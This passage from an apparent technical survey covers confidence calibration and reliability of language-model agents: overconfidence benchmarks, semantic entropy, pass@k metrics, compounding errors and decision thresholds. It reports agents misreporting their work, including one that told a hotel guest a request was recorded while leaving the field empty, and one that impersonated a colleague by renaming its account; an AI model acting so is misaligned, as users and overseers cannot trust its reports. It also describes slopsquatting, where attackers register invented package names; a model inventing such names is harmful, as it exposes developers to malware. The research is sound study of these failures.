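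The first row is what a model would get by stating 100% every time, since its calibration error equals its error rate and its ranking is no better than chance. The new reward fixed this almost completely on familiar questions and about halfway on six datasets the model had not trained on. Prompting the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty lowered its error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

Whether improving calibration lowers accuracy is still disputed. According to the theorem, the reward need not lower accuracy, and in this experiment accuracy fell by less than one point. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, however, reports lower accuracy with existing calibration methods. One of Damani and colleagues' variants, first trained on 500 written analyses of uncertainty, was the best calibrated of their mathematics models, but its accuracy on other subjects fell from about 52% to 44%. *RL-ARC*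 (2026) combines the reward with a confidence score for the reasoning as well as the answer.

### Agents that expect to succeed

An agent has to predict the result of a series of steps, which may include edits, searches and failed tool calls. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can do this on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks. The correct solutions change an average of 107 lines across four files, and automated tests check whether a solution works.

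For each task, one agent wrote the solution and a second agent, running on the same model, estimated the chance of success. The second agent could read the code but not run it. It made its estimates at different stages:

- Before the work began, it saw only the task and the existing code.
- During the work, it saw the first agent's steps so far, at 25%, 50% and 75% of the run.
- Afterwards, it reviewed the finished change, either with a plain request to judge whether it was correct or with instructions to look for bugs first.

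| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Estimate before | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Estimate at 25% | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Estimate at 50% | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| Estimate at 75% | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| Estimate after, plain review | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Estimate after, looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |

With a plain review, Gemini's average estimate of success was 77% for work that succeeded 22% of the time. The estimates fell during the work, but this was a poor warning of failure because they fell by about as much in runs that succeeded as in runs that failed. For Claude, they fell slightly further in the successful runs.

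Seeing the finished work didn't clearly help the models judge whether it had succeeded. The AUROC was 0.62, 0.53 and 0.64 for the three models before the work, and 0.58, 0.51 and 0.55 after a plain review. All three scores fell, but with only 100 tasks, none of the differences is statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible solution draws the reviewer's attention away from how hard the task is. On one task, adding a dark-mode setting to a web browser, the agent estimated a 45% chance of success beforehand because it might not find the exact name of an internal setting. After reading a tidy-looking change, it raised its estimate to 82%, but the change failed.

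Looking for bugs produced the best calibration for all three models. In one example, a plain reviewer gave a one-line change that added a field to a list an 85% chance of success. The bug-hunting reviewer traced the code further, found that a later function would drop the field, and gave the change 25%. It did fail. Bug-hunting reviews cost $0.52 per task instead of $0.23. For GPT-5.2-Codex, estimates fell equally for good and bad solutions, so recalibration would have produced the same improvement at no extra cost. For Gemini and Claude, estimates fell further for bad solutions, which suggests that the reviewers found real evidence, although that difference isn't statistically significant either.

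Giving the same estimate for every task would have scored better than the best method in the study. For GPT-5.2-Codex, a constant estimate of 35% would have produced a Brier score of 0.23, against 0.31 for the best method (lower is better). The corresponding scores are 0.17 and 0.51 for Gemini, and 0.20 and 0.26 for Claude. A developer who knows an agent's success rate on similar tasks would do better to report that rate than the agent's own estimate.

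Newer models still overestimate their success. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to predict their success on command-line tasks from the description alone. On the easier of two benchmarks, the predictions were too high by 13 percentage points for GLM-5.2, the least overconfident model, and by 38 for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. On the harder one, the gaps grew to 15 and 41 points because the models' predictions fell by less than their success rates did.

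Training can help here too. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) rewarded an agent when its stated confidence matched its task results, without lowering its success rate. The trained agent could predict earlier which tasks it would fail, but it could not predict which of several attempts at the same task would fail. In Yang and colleagues' terms, it got better at estimating expected accuracy. This helps in deciding which tasks to hand to a person, but not in picking the best of five finished attempts.

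### Reading the whole trajectory

An outside program can also estimate an agent's chance of success. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, use the token probabilities from every step of a run. Their program summarises these as 48 numbers, such as how much the model's confidence varies within a step, how it changes between steps, how it looks at the first and last steps, and how many steps there are. It then computes a weighted sum of the numbers and converts it to a probability:

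confidence = 1/(1 + e^(−(w·x + b))),

where *x* is the list of 48 numbers and the weights *w* and constant *b* come from past runs whose results are known. One version of the method sets most of the less useful weights to zero. The simplicity is deliberate, because labelled runs are expensive to collect. With 100 to 400 runs to learn from, larger neural networks gave less reliable results.

On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, this version had a calibration error of 0.10 and an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.45 and 0.59 for the agent's stated confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam, the calibration error fell from 0.66 to 0.03, but the AUROC rose only from 0.61 to 0.64. Most of this drop in error came from learning that the agent usually fails such questions, and little came from telling its successful runs from failed ones.

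The weights don't always transfer to new kinds of task. A calibrator trained on simple factual questions worked well on HotpotQA, but its error on GPQA was 0.30, three times that of one trained on GPQA. A calibrator trained on seven datasets transferred better. On GAIA, a test of general assistants that wasn't among the seven, its error was 0.12, slightly below the 0.14 of a calibrator trained on GAIA, although it ranked runs less well. The method also requires token probabilities, which some providers don't supply. Like the status line, it would probably miss the $32,000 sales total.

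### What readers make of it

Most people who use a language model never see a confidence score, so they judge an answer by its wording. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues measured how well people do this in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024). They showed 301 people questions with a model's answer and explanation, and asked them to estimate the probability that the answer was right. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o.

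With ordinary explanations, people could barely tell right answers from wrong ones (AUROC about 0.59 to 0.60). The models' token probabilities separated them better on the same questions (0.75 to 0.78). People also trusted the multiple-choice answers too much. In UC Irvine's (2025) announcement of the published study, Steyvers called this "a disconnect between what LLMs know and what people think they know". The researchers chose to include many questions on which the models had low confidence, so people may misjudge everyday answers less often.

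In a second experiment, the explanations varied in length and began with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". People trusted answers more when the phrase expressed more certainty. They also trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than a bare answer, although the extra text didn't help them spot errors. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with a single sentence stating the answer and how sure the model was.

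Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the ratings in which the phrase matched the model's token probabilities, to simulate a model that reports its confidence accurately. People's ratings became better calibrated and separated right answers from wrong ones more reliably, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't become more accurate. Most participants had no expertise in the subjects, so they could recognise a doubtful answer but couldn't supply a better one.

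## Using repeated samples to detect guessing

Participants in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments saw one answer to each question and had to judge it largely by its wording. A program can instead ask a model the same question several times and compare the answers. They tend to agree in meaning when the model has learned the fact and to differ when it is guessing. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, they got three different dates, so anyone could tell that at least two were wrong without knowing the correct one.

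Developers also use repeated samples to choose an answer. Wang and colleagues (2023) described a method called self-consistency, in which the model works through a problem several times and a program returns the most common final answer. *Entropy Trajectory Shape Predicts LLM Reasoning Reliability* (Zhao, 2026) gives the usual number of attempts as 10 to 40. This method returns an answer even when the attempts barely agree, so a program has to measure the disagreement to detect guessing.

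### Semantic entropy

Farquhar and colleagues presented such a measure, semantic entropy, in *Nature*, in 2024. It has four steps.

1. The program asks the question several times, say ten, and keeps every answer.
2. It groups the answers by meaning. A second model checks whether one answer implies another, and two answers share a group only if each implies the other. "The office is in Paris" implies "The office is in France" but not the reverse, so these two stay apart.
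3. It calculates pᵢ, the share of the answers that fall in group *i*.
4. It computes the entropy of the shares, H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ.

Suppose ten answers about a birthday split into six for one date, three for another and one for a third. The entropy is

−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.90 nats,

the nat being the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Ten identical answers give 0, and ten different ones give ln 10, or about 2.30. A developer can then set a threshold above which the system withholds its answer.

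*Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (Li and Du, 2026) compared semantic entropy with later methods on four sets of short questions, using ten samples per question. The table gives each method's average AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Method | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Mistral Nemo 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
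| Semantic entropy | 0.801 | 0.807 | 0.793 | 0.800 |
| Kernel language entropy (2024) | 0.793 | 0.816 | 0.807 | 0.816 |
| Similarity of each answer to the others | 0.805 | 0.824 | 0.814 | 0.815 |
| Li and Du's method | 0.809 | 0.828 | 0.819 | 0.821 |

Li and Du's method lets an answer belong partly to several groups, because answers often overlap in meaning. It also replaces the usual entropy with Rényi entropy of order 2. If each answer belonged to only one group, this would be −ln Σ pᵢ², where the sum is the chance that two answers drawn at random (with replacement) fall in the same group. The 6–3–1 split gives −ln 0.46, or about 0.78.

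The gain over the original is between 0.8 and 2.6 percentage points, and the much simpler measure in the third row, which uses only the similarity between answers, achieves most of it. The number of samples makes a bigger difference. With the smallest model, Li and Du's method scored 0.73 with three samples, 0.77 with five, and 0.81 with both ten and 50, so the remaining mistakes don't come from sampling too little.

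### Wrong answers that repeat

Semantic entropy is meant to detect what researchers call confabulations, which are arbitrary answers that change from one attempt to the next. It can't detect a false answer that the model gives every time.

Suppose a model is asked 100 questions several times each. It gives the same correct answer every time to 60, repeats a common misconception every time on 10, and guesses on 30, with no two guesses to the same question matching. Keeping only the answers that agree across samples leaves 70, of which 10 are wrong. Taking more samples would not lower this 14% error rate.

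Kalai and colleagues tried a check of this kind on SimpleQA, comparing two answers per question. About a quarter of the GPT-5 answers that passed were wrong. Some of these may have matched by luck, or the model may have misjudged whether the two answers agreed. But two random guesses at a name or a date would seldom match, so the model probably makes many of these errors consistently.

Majority voting makes errors more frequent when a model consistently favors the wrong answer. If a question has two possible answers and each sample is right only 40% of the time, the majority vote of 101 samples is right about 2% of the time.

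The decoder draws each sample from a model independently, but every sample depends on the same training, so they can all share the same error. Similarly, ten people who read the same newspaper may each describe a story in their own words, but if the newspaper got it wrong, they will all repeat the mistake.

Post-training can make a model repeat the same guess. When Qwen3-8B answered 42 to every request for a random number, the semantic entropy of its answers was zero, although no single number was correct. If a model likewise answers 1 January whenever it is asked for a birthday it hasn't learned, its guesses will look like recalled facts. Raising the temperature would spread the guesses out, but it would also disturb answers the model has learned.

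### Invented package names

Programmers build software from packages, ready-made pieces of code that they install by name from a public registry, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. Language models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. Installing one usually fails, but anyone can register an unused name, so an attacker can publish malicious code under it and wait for a model to recommend it. Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation coined the term "slopsquatting" for this in April 2025, according to Root.cz's *Pětina balíčků nabízených AI neexistuje. Útočníci je vytvoří a doplní malwarem*.

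In the original study, Spracklen and colleagues tested 16 models from 2023 and 2024 and found that about a fifth of the packages the models named did not exist. They then reran prompts that had produced an invented name, ten times each. Root.cz reports that 43% of the invented names came back in all ten runs and 39% never came back. Asking again would therefore expose many inventions, but the 43% that came back every time would pass a ten-sample check for agreement.

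Taking the randomness out of decoding doesn't solve the problem either, because an invented package name is often the model's most probable output. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models and found that 24.7% of Python packages were invented with ordinary sampling and 19.3% with greedy decoding. Letting the models look up information about real packages cut the rate to 11.5%.

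In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) built a coding agent that retries at a higher temperature whenever a checker flags a package. Llama 3.1 8B produced 114 flagged responses, and retrying fixed 28. The agent passed 85 of the remaining cases to Llama 3.3 70B, a larger model from the same family, which fixed only 14. Raj and Sahu conclude that models from one family share their errors and recommend pairing models from different families.

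That explanation is plausible, but they didn't try an unrelated model, and about a third of their 300 prompts were written to provoke inventions, which might fool any model. The checker also made mistakes. Of its 179 flags, 36 were for "pil", but "import PIL" is the correct way to load Pillow, a common image library. The checker would reject any correct use of that line on every retry, which would make errors look more persistent than they were.

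*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) gives the latest measurements, which exclude correct import lines of this kind where they are identifiable. Churilov ran the original study's prompts on five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2, and between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned were invented. The original study's averages were 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones.

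All five models invented 104 of the same package names. These are under 5% of the distinct names in the data but about 42% of the mentions of nonexistent packages. More than half are one character away from a real package name. Churilov suggests that the models learned some of them from the same public tutorials and posts, which refer to packages by informal names. If so, another company's model will sometimes repeat the error when used as a check. The overlap may be smaller for any one question, because the models could have produced a shared name for different prompts. The study also took only one sample per prompt, so it can't show how often a name recurs from run to run.

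Few invented package names have led to a confirmed attack. Of 2,282 invented names that Churilov tracked, 25 were registered within about six months, and at least one of those packages contained malware, which npm removed. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had previously been used for malware. According to Root.cz, the firm Koi Security described a campaign called PhantomRaven in October 2025 and linked its package names to slopsquatting. The names alone do not prove that anyone installed the packages on a model's advice.

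Harmless packages show better how widely an invented name can spread. Willison, in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, describes how security researcher Bar Lanyado registered "huggingface-cli", a name that models kept inventing, and counted 30,000 downloads in three months. Another invented name, "react-codeshift", appears to blend the names of two real packages. It spread to 237 code repositories as people copied instruction files for agents, according to The Hacker News' *Fake Python Spellchecker Packages on PyPI Delivered Hidden Remote Access Trojan* (2026). Mynavi News' *AIが「存在しないパッケージ」を推薦、20万種類超を確認 新たな攻撃の入口に* (2026) reports that a researcher registered the name to keep attackers from taking it, and that downloads followed. Some of these downloads may have come from automated scanners.

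Agents also invent names for things other than packages. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (Spira, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in controlled tests, agents invented predictable names for code repositories in up to 85% of cases and for add-on skills in up to 100%.

One request to the registry shows whether a package exists, which repeated sampling cannot do. But if a stranger has registered a name the model invented, the request succeeds, and the agent needs other evidence, such as who maintains the package and how long it has been available.

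### Signals from a single response

Since repeated sampling costs money, researchers have looked for signs of guessing in a single response. One candidate is *perplexity*, which measures how improbable a text is according to the model. Its logarithm is the average of −ln *p* over the tokens, where *p* is the probability that the model gave each token. A log-perplexity of 0 means that the model gave every token a probability of 1.

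Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, prove that low perplexity doesn't guarantee a correct answer. Their proof covers a wide class of transformers that copy strings of 0s and 1s with greedy decoding. Suppose a model can copy a string of zeros of any length correctly and with high confidence. If the last zero in a long enough string is changed to a 1, the model's calculations hardly change, so it still writes a zero there. This mistake barely affects the perplexity, which is averaged over the whole string.

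Suppose the model gives each correct zero a probability of 0.999 and the final 1 a probability of 0.001. Averaged over the digits, the log-perplexity of the correct string is 0.69 if it has ten digits and 0.008 if it has 1,000. The model's wrong copy looks even more certain, with a log-perplexity of 0.001, because every digit in it had a probability of 0.999.

A test with Gemma 3 4B, an ordinary language model, showed the same trend with more noise. The theorem proves that some confident errors must exist, but it doesn't establish how common they are in answers to everyday questions. Veličković and colleagues were mainly concerned with people who use perplexity to choose between models.

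Zhao looked instead at how a model's uncertainty changes as it reasons. After each step of a solution, the model finishes the problem five times from that point, and a program computes the entropy of the five final answers. The solution counts as steady if the entropy never rises by more than a tiny tolerance from one step to the next.

| Test | Right, steady solutions | Right, other solutions |
|---|---|---|
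| School arithmetic, 300 problems (pilot) | 68.8% | 46.8% |
| School arithmetic, 1,319 problems | 93.2% | 81.7% |
| Harder mathematics, 500 problems | 63.7% | 30.4% |

In the pilot, the total fall in entropy did not predict whether the answer was right, partly because some wrong solutions converge quickly on an answer, which produces a large fall. Steadiness was a better predictor, but 31% of the steady solutions were still wrong. Accuracy was 63% in the pilot and about 90% in the full arithmetic test, so something other than the number of problems probably changed between them.

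This method examines a single solution but needs several extra samples at every step. Zhao estimates that it uses about 1,500 tokens per question, an eighth of what voting over 40 solutions uses. By the same figures, voting over five solutions would also use 1,500 tokens, and Zhao found that it could be slightly more accurate when both methods answered the same share of questions. Asking the model whether its answer was right did no better than chance.

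### Sampling a long agent run

Asking a model for a birthday ten times takes little compute, but an agent may make 50 tool calls before it answers, so ten runs could require 500. Each run would also need its own copy of the files and databases, or ten runs might send ten emails or make ten payments.

The results are also harder to compare. Two working programs can share almost no code, so a developer would have to run them to find out whether they do the same thing. A developer with good tests for that could simply test the first program.

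Resampling only an important decision, such as the amount of a payment, takes less compute than repeating the whole run. If every step uses the same amount of compute, nine extra samples at one step of a 50-step run add 18% to the total, while nine extra runs add 900%. But samples taken at one step share everything that happened earlier in the run, including any mistakes.

For the sales table with half its rows missing, ten samples of the final answer would probably all report $32,000, giving an entropy of zero. Ten complete runs would probably also agree, because each would receive the same incomplete table.

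## How much an agent varies from run to run

Repeated runs can't expose an error that every run shares, but they do show how often an agent succeeds and whether it succeeds at the same tasks each time. Evaluators summarise them with two figures. *Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of *k* runs succeeds, and *pass^k* is the probability that all *k* succeed. If the runs are independent and each succeeds with probability θ,

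pass@k = 1 − (1 − θ)ᵏ and pass^k = θᵏ.

A benchmark's figures are the averages of these values over its tasks.

Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of success on every task. Its pass@5 is 99.97% and its pass^5 is 32.8%. Another agent always succeeds at 80% of the tasks and always fails at the rest, so its pass@*k* and pass^*k* are both 80% for any *k*. A leaderboard based on average success would rank the two agents equally.

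A company could try the all-or-nothing agent once on each task, then rely on it for the tasks where it succeeded. With the other agent, a successful trial would not help predict the next attempt. If the company used that agent five times a day, it would see at least one failure on about two days in three.

Evaluators don't know θ, so they estimate both figures from a limited number of runs. Suppose an agent succeeds in 15 of 20 runs. There are 15,504 ways to pick a set of five from the 20 runs. Only one of these sets consists entirely of failures, so the estimated pass@5 is 99.99%. All five runs succeed in 3,003 of the sets, so the estimated pass^5 is 19.4%. Raising the observed success rate to the fifth power gives 23.7%, and this method overestimates pass^k on average.

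### Office tasks, 20 times each

Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, ran 18 models 20 times on each of 507 tasks in customer service and office support, such as changing a hotel booking or giving an employee access to an application. Their test system, ThinkingBox, gives the agent a fictional company's databases and a simulated customer, then compares the final records with the correct ones. This comparison can catch errors like the one described in Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job*, where an agent tells a hotel guest that it has added a request for a quiet room but leaves the field for special requests empty.

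| Model | Average success | Tasks never passed | Tasks with mixed results | Tasks passed all 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 106 | 160 | 241 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 45 | 334 | 128 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 147 | 129 | 231 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 31 | 408 | 68 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 54 | 415 | 38 |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have almost the same average, but the number of tasks Astra passed on every run is more than three times Kimi-K3's. Kimi-K3 passed 476 tasks at least once, the most of any model, while Astra passed 360. Astra is therefore closer to an agent that passes the same tasks on every run and fails the rest, while Kimi-K3 is closer to one that might pass or fail any task on a given run.

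An agent that passes a task 20 times in a row may still fail it on some runs. An agent with a true success rate of 86% would pass 20 times in a row about 5% of the time. The simulated customer also adds variation, because it is a language model that words its replies differently from run to run.

The counts in the table are safer to compare than the published pass^20 figures. Li and colleagues give GPT-5.4 a pass^20 of 30.62%, using the shortcut of raising each task's success rate to the 20th power. Microsoft gives 25.25%, or 128 of 507 tasks. Li and colleagues' figure for Claude Opus 5 also matches a plain count, so their pass^20 column seems to mix the two methods.

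### Consistency is not the same as success

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models five times per task on two benchmarks. One was GAIA, and the other was a set of 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench whose answer keys other researchers had checked. They score the consistency of an agent's outcomes on each task as (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the share of runs that succeeded. Five successes or five failures score 1, a four-to-one split scores 0.36 and a three-to-two split scores 0.04. (An error in the preprint's formula gave every mixed result a zero.)

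In Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which publishes the corrected results, the agents' average consistency scores range from 0.55 to 0.87. With five runs per task, a score of 0.87 means that two runs of the same task ended differently about 8% of the time, and 0.55 means about 28%. The least accurate agent succeeded in only 17% of its runs but scored 0.80, because failing every time also counts as consistent. For a buyer who wants dependable success, pass^k is a better measure.

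Over the 24 months of model releases in the study, accuracy rose considerably, but reliability, an overall score that combines consistency with other measures, improved only slightly. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways of solving a task, which makes their runs differ more. Agents tended to use the same kinds of action in each run but in different orders. The researchers left reasoning models on their default settings and set the temperature to zero where they could, though this doesn't remove all variation.

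Real users also phrase the same request in different ways. When Rabanser and colleagues reworded the instructions without changing their meaning, the agents kept 76% to 96% of their original accuracy. Most of the agents lost more accuracy from rewording than from injected tool faults.

### What a verifier changes

An agent that varies from run to run can be more useful than a consistent one if something can recognise a good result. Suppose a company runs each task five times and has a verifier that never makes mistakes. An agent with an 80% chance of success on every task will almost always produce at least one success for the verifier to find. An agent that always succeeds on 80% of tasks and always fails on the rest will still fail a fifth of them, however often it tries. Without a verifier, the user gets one result from either agent, with an 80% chance that it is right, and can't tell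 whether it is.

Most real verifiers make mistakes. Suppose each attempt is right with probability *p*, and the verifier accepts every right result but also a share *f* of the wrong ones. If the agent keeps trying until the verifier accepts a result, that result is right with probability

p/(p + (1 − p)f).

If each attempt has a 30% chance of being right (p = 0.3), 90% of the results a verifier accepts are right when it accepts 5% of wrong results, but only 39% are right when it accepts 67% of them. Allowing more attempts doesn't raise these figures, because each new attempt is also another chance to accept a wrong result.

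Li and colleagues tested how often simple checks accept failed work, using 79,853 failed runs by 12 models. About 85% of these runs ended normally with a closing message. In 67% of them, the agent also made a call intended to change a record, and the last tool reply contained no explicit error. If a company used all of these signs as its verifier, at most 44% of the runs that passed would be right, compared with 34% of all runs.

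Each retry or repeated sample needs its own copy of the data, which ThinkingBox provides. In live use, retrying and repeated sampling are easier in software development than at a refunds desk, because developers can test several versions of a program and discard the failures before anyone uses it.

Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pass@k*, object to judging coding agents by their best attempt. They argue that attempts are slow and expensive, so an engineer runs the agent once and needs it to work. They also warn against calculating pass@k by counting the tests on one program as separate attempts. A program that passes four of its ten tests has failed, but this mistake gives it a pass@5 of 97.6%. They demonstrate the problem only in their own benchmark and mostly with synthetic data, so it isn't clear how many other evaluators make this mistake. Their replacement, "reliability@k",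 still counts a task as solved if any of *k* attempts succeeds, so for *k* above 1 it doesn't measure whether the agent works on a single attempt, which is what they say engineers need.

In a small trial, a coding agent's measured success depended on how success was defined. The agent attempted five tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, once each. Its programs passed 80% of the hidden tests on average, but it solved only one task. Two of its failed attempts passed every test of the program's existing behaviour but didn't make the requested change.

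Variation is also useful in training. Li and colleagues had Qwen3.8-27B attempt each training task eight times and reinforced the attempts that passed. They left out tasks that the model almost always or almost never solved, because when all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, no attempt is better than the others. After training, the model's average success rate on 507 test tasks it had not trained on rose from 51.7% to 60.8%. Training with a verifier can thus help an agent succeed more often in later runs without one.

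### Errors over a long task

A long task gives an agent many chances to fail within a single run. Suppose each step succeeds with probability 0.99, the steps are independent, and one mistake ruins the task. An agent then completes 100 steps with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 36.6%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) calculate in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that if each step succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of completing the task falls to *s* after about ln(*s*)/ln(*p*) steps. For a 50% chance of success, that is 69 steps at 99% reliability and 693 at 99.9%, so a small improvement per step can make much longer tasks possible.

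This calculation is too pessimistic when agents can correct their mistakes. A coding agent that sees a test fail may fix the bug and continue. If an agent corrected half of its mistakes before they did any harm, it would complete the same 100 steps 60.6% of the time. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports on 1,122 runs with at least one mistake and an average of about six. Language models judged that the agents still solved the task in 30.5% of these runs, although they kept acting without correcting the error in 72.6%.

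The calculation overestimates success when mistakes make later steps less reliable. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a deliberately simple task, in which they gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. Each turn, they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns its chance of having made no mistake was below 50%. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, that chance would have taken 69 turns to fall below 50%.

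To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of earlier turns so that a chosen share of the totals were wrong. They scored only whether the model updated the previous total correctly, so an inherited error didn't count against it. Even with an error-free record, models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, apparently because the text had grown long. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose, an effect they call *self-conditioning*. It may occur because models are trained to continue text plausibly, and more mistakes are a plausible continuation of a record full of them.

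Larger models had the same problem, but models that reasoned before answering did not. In a separate test that asked for all the steps in one response, GPT-5 with reasoning completed more than 2,100 steps. The task also matters, since models in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) did better at adding 1 to a written counter at each step than at Sinha and colleagues' running sum.

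Reasoning doesn't protect an agent from every early mistake, because a false belief can persist even if every later calculation is correct. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was stored. The agent renamed its chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and then spent 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

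They also had a language model annotate 95 failed runs by systems of cooperating agents. The mistake that led to the failure typically occurred 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence of the mistake before the failure, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. Since the sample includes only failed runs, it can't show how often agents notice such evidence and recover.

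When errors cause more errors, they occur in clusters. *World Model Science* (2026) found such clusters in long runs, and the largest grew from 7 errors to 490 as the tasks got longer. Clustering changes how errors are spread across runs, even if the average error rate stays the same. If 1% of all steps are wrong but errors come in bursts of ten, a burst starts at only about one step in 1,000. About 90% of 100-step runs would then contain no errors, compared with 36.6% if errors were independent, and most of the remaining runs would contain about ten.

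There was a similar pattern in Vending-Bench, a test in which agents run a simulated vending-machine business. According to *The Horizon Gap* (2026), capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs in which it got stuck in a loop and rarely recovered. These breakdowns were not clearly related to how full the model's context was. An average profit would not show them, just as an average success rate does not show which tasks an agent can be trusted with.

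### Failures too rare to appear in tests

Suppose an agent completes 300 test runs without a failure. If the runs are independent and the agent's true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is just under 1%, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. The true rate may be far lower, but the result is also compatible with about 1,000 failures in 100,000 uses.

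After *n* runs without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. To bring it down to one in 100,000, a developer would need about 300,000 such runs. Rabanser and colleagues cite a target in American aviation of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Demonstrating that rate by testing alone would take three billion hours, or about 342,000 years. Aviation and nuclear engineers therefore also model the ways a system could fail.

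Tests are much better at finding common failures than rare ones. If an agent fails 5% of the time, 59 runs have a 95% chance of including at least one failure. A single failure is enough to prove that the problem exists, but no number of successful runs can rule it out.

The bound applies only to conditions like those in the test. ThinkingBox's simulated customers are cooperative, keep the same goal and are told not to invent facts. If an agent makes mistakes only when a customer changes their mind, no number of runs with these customers will reveal those mistakes. The bound also assumes that the test detects every failure. For 477 of the 507 tasks, ThinkingBox checks the records but not the final message, so an agent that updates the records correctly and then misinforms the customer passes.

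A failure rate doesn't show how much harm the failures do either. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that most agent failures are benign but some are catastrophic. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaved safely 99% of the time and caused a catastrophe in the other 1% could still get a good average.

Testers can learn more about rare failures by creating the conditions that might cause them. Suppose a payment service times out once in 1,000 uses. Then 300 ordinary runs have a 74% chance of including no timeouts. If testers force a timeout in each of 300 runs and the agent handles them all correctly, it probably mishandles at most 1% of timeouts. That limits failures from this cause to about one in 100,000 uses, which is 1,000 times stricter than the bound from 300 ordinary runs. But this limit doesn't cover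 failures from causes that the testers haven't thought of.

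## Choosing between answering, asking, handing over and stopping

Tests can estimate how often an agent fails, but the agent still has to decide whether to go ahead with each task. In 1957, the engineer C. K. Chow worked out the basic rule for this decision while studying machines that read printed characters. Such a machine could reject an unclear character and leave it to a person, so researchers call this the *reject option*.

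Suppose a wrong action has a loss of 100, handing the task to a person has a loss of 5, and a right action has no loss. Let *p* be the probability that the agent's action is right.

1. Acting costs (1 − p) × 100 on average.
2. Handing over costs 5 whatever the value of *p*.
3. Acting is therefore cheaper when (1 − p) × 100 < 5, which means p > 0.95.

If an error causes a loss of *L* and a hand-over causes a loss of *d*, the agent should act only when its probability of being correct, *p*, is greater than 1 − *d*/*L*. A test that penalises wrong answers sets a confidence threshold in the same way. With a hand-over loss of 5, the threshold is 99.5% when an error causes a loss of 1,000 and 50% when it causes a loss of 10. An agent that applies one threshold to every task will act too often on some tasks and hand over too often on others.

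The calculation assumes that the person never makes mistakes. If the person gets 2% of the tasks wrong, handing over costs 5 + 2 = 7, and the threshold falls to 93%.

The same comparison can include asking and stopping. Suppose the agent is 80% sure, asking the customer a question has a loss of 1, and the reply would make the agent 98% sure. Suppose also that leaving the task undone has a loss of 10. The expected loss is 20 for acting at once, 5 for handing over, and 3 for asking first (1 for the question plus 2 for the remaining risk of error), so the agent should ask. But asking only helps if the customer knows the missing fact, and Cursor's customers didn't know why the software kept logging them out.

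An overconfident agent will break Chow's rule while appearing to follow it. Suppose an agent states 99% confidence on 600 of 1,000 tasks and gets 98% of those right. It states 96% confidence on the other 400 but gets only 85% right. Both stated confidences are above the threshold, so the agent acts every time and makes 72 errors, for a total loss of 7,200. Handing over all 1,000 tasks would have reduced the loss to 5,000. Handing over only the 400 would have reduced it to 3,200, including the loss from the agent's 12 errors on the rest. The gap between 96% confidence and 85% accuracy is modest compared with those of the coding agents that Kaddour and colleagues tested.

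### Risk and coverage

A developer can find a good threshold without trusting the agent's percentages, as long as the agent tends to be more confident when it is right. She runs the agent on tasks with known answers and sorts the results by confidence. For each possible cut-off, she works out the *coverage*, the share of tasks that the agent would do itself, and the *risk*, the error rate on those tasks. Plotting one against the other gives a *risk–coverage curve*. Here is an invented example with 1,000 tasks and the same costs as before:

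| Tasks the agent does itself | Errors | Coverage | Risk | Total cost |
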